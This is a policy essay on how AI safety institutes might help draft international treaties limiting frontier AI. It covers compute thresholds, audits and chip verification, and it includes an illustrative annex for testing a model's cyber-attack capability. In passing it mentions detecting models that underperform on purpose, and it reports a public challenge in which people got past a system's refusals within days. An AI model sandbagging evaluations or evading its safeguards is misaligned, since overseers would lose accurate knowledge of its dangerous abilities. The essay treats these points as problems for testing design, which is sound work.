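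She rated the first group highly for speed, which now looks optimistic given that the network took 20 months to produce its first best-practice document. She had already warned that most institutes, including the British one, would need wider mandates and more staff to set standards.

Her three groups can also work in sequence. The Seoul signatories could write a standard and then submit it to the ISO committee, where a much larger set of countries would revise and approve it. Treaty negotiators could treat an annex drafted by the network the same way, as a first version from a small group that a larger group has to accept.

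### Audits above a compute threshold

The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues gives the institutes more power than the others do. The institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to count the compute and revise both when necessary. They or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold several times during development, with access to its inner workings. They could also demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk stays below a set level. Accredited private firms could check a developer's security and management.

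The paper's abstract describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development", but its detailed recommendations give the institutes less power. If they find the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty must make sure that development pauses. This arrangement suits the institutes better, since most of them have no enforcement power, but it also gives a government that dislikes a finding some room to delay.

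The weakest part of this design is that the institutes would choose the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by up to a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ operations, suggested by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. A 2023 American executive order set its reporting requirement higher still, at 10²⁶. Better measurement cannot settle the disagreement, because a government that wants to restrict most development will prefer a low number, and one that wants to examine only a few models will prefer a high one.

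However, there is a good argument for giving the institutes some control over the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so any fixed compute threshold gradually lets through more dangerous models. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work the paper cites, suggested revising the threshold as often as every couple of months. Ministers cannot meet that often, but they could decide which level of ability should trigger the duty and let the institutes work out how much compute currently produces that level.

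Audits would also require countries to trust each other's results. Some tests need security clearance and deep access to a model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect the institutes would need to recognise each other's findings. Britain might accept an American result without repeating the test, but China probably would not unless its experts could watch or repeat it. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a proposal by Marta Ziosi and others for regional institutes to help countries that have none.

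### Verification

These proposals mostly verify a treaty by tracking chips to find out whether governments and companies are hiding something. Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, so inspectors can count and locate the chips more easily than they can judge a model's behaviour.

Under the conditional treaty, cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and authorities would monitor chip sales and the energy use of data centres. Inspectors, possibly from an international body, would visit sites. Belfield mentions a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. He also proposes allowing only countries that comply with the international agency's rules to import advanced chips.

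Scher and colleagues go much further. Their agreement would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments could order up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the US and China, which would also run their own checks.

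These jobs need customs officers, intelligence analysts and chip engineers more than people who test AI models. The institutes' skills would be useful in one part of this system, where the technical body could test models trained within the limits to learn whether the limits still prevented developers from creating models with dangerous abilities.

### What the treaty says and what it leaves for later

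Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations and requires inspectors to approve training between 10²² and 10²⁴. They describe many of their numbers as guesses, included to make the draft concrete. They think a real agreement might leave such details out, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later arrangements between each country and the IAEA.

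They leave other matters to annexes that somebody would have to finish later. The unfinished matters include the exact definition of an AI chip, the list of chip-making equipment, the methods for monitoring a training run and the approved ways to destroy a chip. Most of these concern hardware, so the network's present work would help with only a small part.

Some definitions in the main text are also policy choices. The 16-chip limit, for example, partly determines who bears the burden of the agreement. The paper estimates that a developer with 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A lower limit would make secret training harder, but it would require more small companies and laboratories to hand over their chips for monitoring. The paper considers 8 chips a possible alternative.

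Under the draft, the technical body could propose new definitions and methods, but an executive council could veto them. The council would start with two members, the US and China, and either could veto a proposal alone. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers the related question of who should decide when limits on AI can be relaxed. A council of experts could do it, but Finke expects governments to resist. One government may worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI systems, and the experts may not share either priority. Governments could also be more or less cautious than the experts. Leaving the decision to experts would look like a loss of sovereignty,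 so fewer states would join the treaty.

His solution is a new organisation that proposes conditions for relaxing the limits, which the parties can then accept or reject. If they cannot agree within five years, they may extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Scher and colleagues similarly have specialists propose technical changes, which governments can refuse. The network could propose such changes to a testing annex without any authority to decide what the parties accept.

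Finke also considered limiting AI by what it can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks on its own. This would target the danger more directly than a compute limit, but nobody has yet defined capability levels precisely enough to stop people from gaming them.

### A sample annex on cyber capability

The annex below is an illustration. No government or institute has proposed it. It assumes that the main treaty already requires governments to have powerful models tested for dangerous cyber capability. The letters stand for values that governments would have to fill in.

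1. **Scope.** Before releasing a model trained with more than X operations, the developer shall give a designated institute full access to it.
2. **Test set.** The institute shall use 300 tasks that the developer has not seen. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a realistic computer system.
3. **Elicitation effort.** Two teams shall each spend at least H hours improving the model's instructions and tools, using separate practice tasks. The developer shall switch off the model's safeguards.
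4. **Scoring.** The model shall attempt each task ten times. It passes a task if at least one attempt succeeds.
5. **Error margin.** The institute shall report a 95% range for the score, allowing for the choice of tasks and for differences between laboratories.
6. **Disclosure.** The institute shall publish the score, the range and the method. It shall show the tasks only to the parties in group G.
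7. **Revision.** The institutes shall propose new tasks when the old ones no longer distinguish between models. The new tasks take effect after D days unless a party objects.
8. **Threshold and consequence.** If the whole range lies above T%, the government responsible for the developer shall take action C.

The network could already write much of this. Almost every clause also contains something that needs research or a political decision.

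| Part | The network could write now | Needs new research | Political choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How to report training compute | How compute relates to cyber skill | X, and whether military models are included |
| Test set | Rules for secrecy and for finding faulty tasks | Tasks that predict success in real attacks | Who keeps the tasks |
| Elicitation effort | Separate practice tasks, full records | How much effort is enough for an AI agent | H, if longer tests delay a release |
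| Scoring | Human checks on automatic scoring | How to tell when a model underperforms on purpose | Whether one success in ten should count |
| Error margin | The range due to the choice of tasks | The size of differences between laboratories | Who gets the benefit of the doubt |
| Disclosure | The contents of the public report | How much detail would help an attacker | Who belongs to group G |
| Revision | Signs that a test is out of date | How to compare scores on old and new tasks | D, and what happens after an objection |
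| Threshold and consequence | Which existing models would exceed a given T | Which score corresponds to real danger | T and C |

The first column mostly applies the members' July 2026 guidance, which does not yet cover AI agents. A small group from the institutes could probably adapt it for a first draft within months.

The biggest research problem is designing the tasks. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless in practice. Solving a prepared puzzle is easier than breaking into a hospital's network, where the attacker must also choose a target and avoid detection. Righetti suggests designing tests around the evidence that would persuade a sceptical policymaker. His example for biological weapons is a trial of whether people without expertise could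 make one with the model's help. A similar cyber trial could compare how far novices got in attacking a simulated network with and without the model.

The elicitation clause also needs research, because nobody knows how many hours are enough. Finke describes a test of safeguards in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. That experiment tested a model's refusals rather than its hacking skills, but tests of hacking skills probably have the same limitation. If an annex set a fixed number of hours, the test would measure what two teams could get out of a model in that time, and thousands of outsiders might get more.

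An ordinary-looking rule such as the scoring clause can decide the outcome. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 65% for ten attempts and more than 99% for fifty. If evaluators averaged the attempts instead, it would score 10%.

The right rule depends on the kind of attacker governments have in mind. The clause as written suits an attacker who can practise on a copy of the target and so needs only one success. If the first failed attempt would set off an alarm, the attacker needs a reliable model, and the average would be a better guide. The institutes can explain this to negotiators, but governments have to decide which attack they most want to prevent.

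Suppose a model passes 162 of the 300 tasks, or 54%. The choice of tasks gives a margin of error of about 5.6 points. If trials had shown that differences between laboratories add a margin of 4 points, and the two sources of error are independent, the combined margin is √(5.6² + 4²), or about 6.9 points, which gives a range of 47% to 61%. With T set at 50, clause 8 would not apply, because part of that range is below the threshold. A model would need to score about 57% before its government had to act.

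The threshold T and the action C are the most political parts of the annex. A country with well-protected networks might accept a higher T than one whose hospitals and power stations run old software. Action C could be a confidential warning to other governments, a delay while companies repaired the weaknesses the model had found, or a ban on release. Governments would probably negotiate T and C together, since a country that refused a low threshold for a ban might accept the same threshold for a warning. Specialists could prepare for the negotiation by listing which existing models fall above and below several possible thresholds.

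### Political choices in technical clauses

Drafters of an annex can make political choices without anyone noticing. Whoever wrote "ten times" into clause 4 helped decide which companies' models would exceed the threshold, but the number looks like routine laboratory procedure. Even the drafters may not notice the choice if they have all always run the test that way. Most countries have no AI institute, so their delegates would struggle to tell how a different number would have changed the outcome.

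This objection is sound, and Fort's proposal supports it. She proposes that like-minded countries set thresholds, because they share an attitude to risk. The objection is a good reason to keep some decisions away from the network, but a weaker one for excluding it from drafting altogether. Without its technical help, the diplomats writing the clauses would have to make the same choices with less understanding of their effects.

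Negotiators can reserve the political choices for themselves. They could tell the institutes to leave certain values blank, as the sample annex does by using letters in their place. They could also require the drafters to list the alternatives they rejected and show how each would have changed the results. For clause 4, this would mean scoring the same models both by the average and by one success in ten, and reporting every model that crossed the threshold under only one of the two methods.

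The same check could help distinguish technical clauses from political ones after the treaty was in force. Before changing a method, the institutes would apply the old and new versions to an agreed set of existing models. The change could take effect quickly if every model stayed on the same side of the threshold, but governments would have to approve it if any model crossed. In an emergency, the institutes could make a temporary change like the thirty-day one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

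Such a check would miss some political effects. A new method might treat current models alike and still favour one country's next generation of models. Clauses on secrecy and access affect governments' power without changing any score, so negotiators would have to reserve those clauses by name.

Reviewing the institutes' work also takes expertise. Scher and colleagues' draft gives the veto only to members of the executive council, initially the US and China, both of which can afford their own specialists. Other countries would have to accept whatever those two allowed. A treaty with wider membership could let any party ask an institute of its choice to repeat the comparison, with a common fund covering the cost. Countries without an institute would then have some way to challenge a clause before they agreed to it.
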